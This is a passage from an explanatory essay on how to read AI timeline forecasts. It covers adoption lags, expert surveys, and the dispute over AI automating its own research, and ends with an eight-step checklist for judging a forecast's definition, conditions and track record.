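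The language record therefore supports a narrower claim than theirs, that the lag depends on what else has to change. It can be a few months when only the software changes, and decades when people need new equipment or new habits. Recent figures on work fit this. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, but that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

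For the same reason, a forecast of AGI is a poor guide to when AI will matter. LEAP's experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be at least comparable to electricity's, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance that AGI, as the panel defined it, will exist by 2039.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree most sharply with the AI Futures Project about AI research itself. A laboratory that automates its own research resembles Google replacing its translation software. It is a single organisation that controls the systems, and its staff are eager to use them, so slow institutions are unlikely to hold it back for long. But Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap in ability between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.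 METR, by contrast, estimates that AI is already speeding up a leading company. Both can be true if AI speeds up the easily checked parts of research while people still do the rest. The date of a Superhuman AI Researcher would then depend on when AI can do the remaining parts. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, so this disagreement should be easier to resolve than most.

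### Reading a new timeline

1. Find the definition, then imagine the date passing. If no observation would oblige the forecaster to admit a miss, as with "AGI 2027", there is nothing to score.
2. Check what kind of date it is. In Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' most likely year, and their medians were later. LEAP's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century.
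3. Note the conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is void if governments or companies deliberately slow development a good deal.
4. Work out the wait from the day of the forecast, and compare it with past forecasts of similar length and breadth. Try more than one group of cases.
5. Look up what the same people said before and whether they went back to check. Lee reports that Benaich scored his ten predictions for the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and required every condition of a prediction to hold.
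6. Count sources of evidence, not forecasts. Several of the early dates published in November 2026 rest on the same METR report.
7. Look for predictions that come due sooner. Redwood Research wished that Anthropic had said what should happen on the way to powerful AI, because those steps would have shown early whether the forecast was on track.
8. Decide whether the date is for an ability or for its use. If it is for use, ask what people would have to buy, learn or reorganise first.
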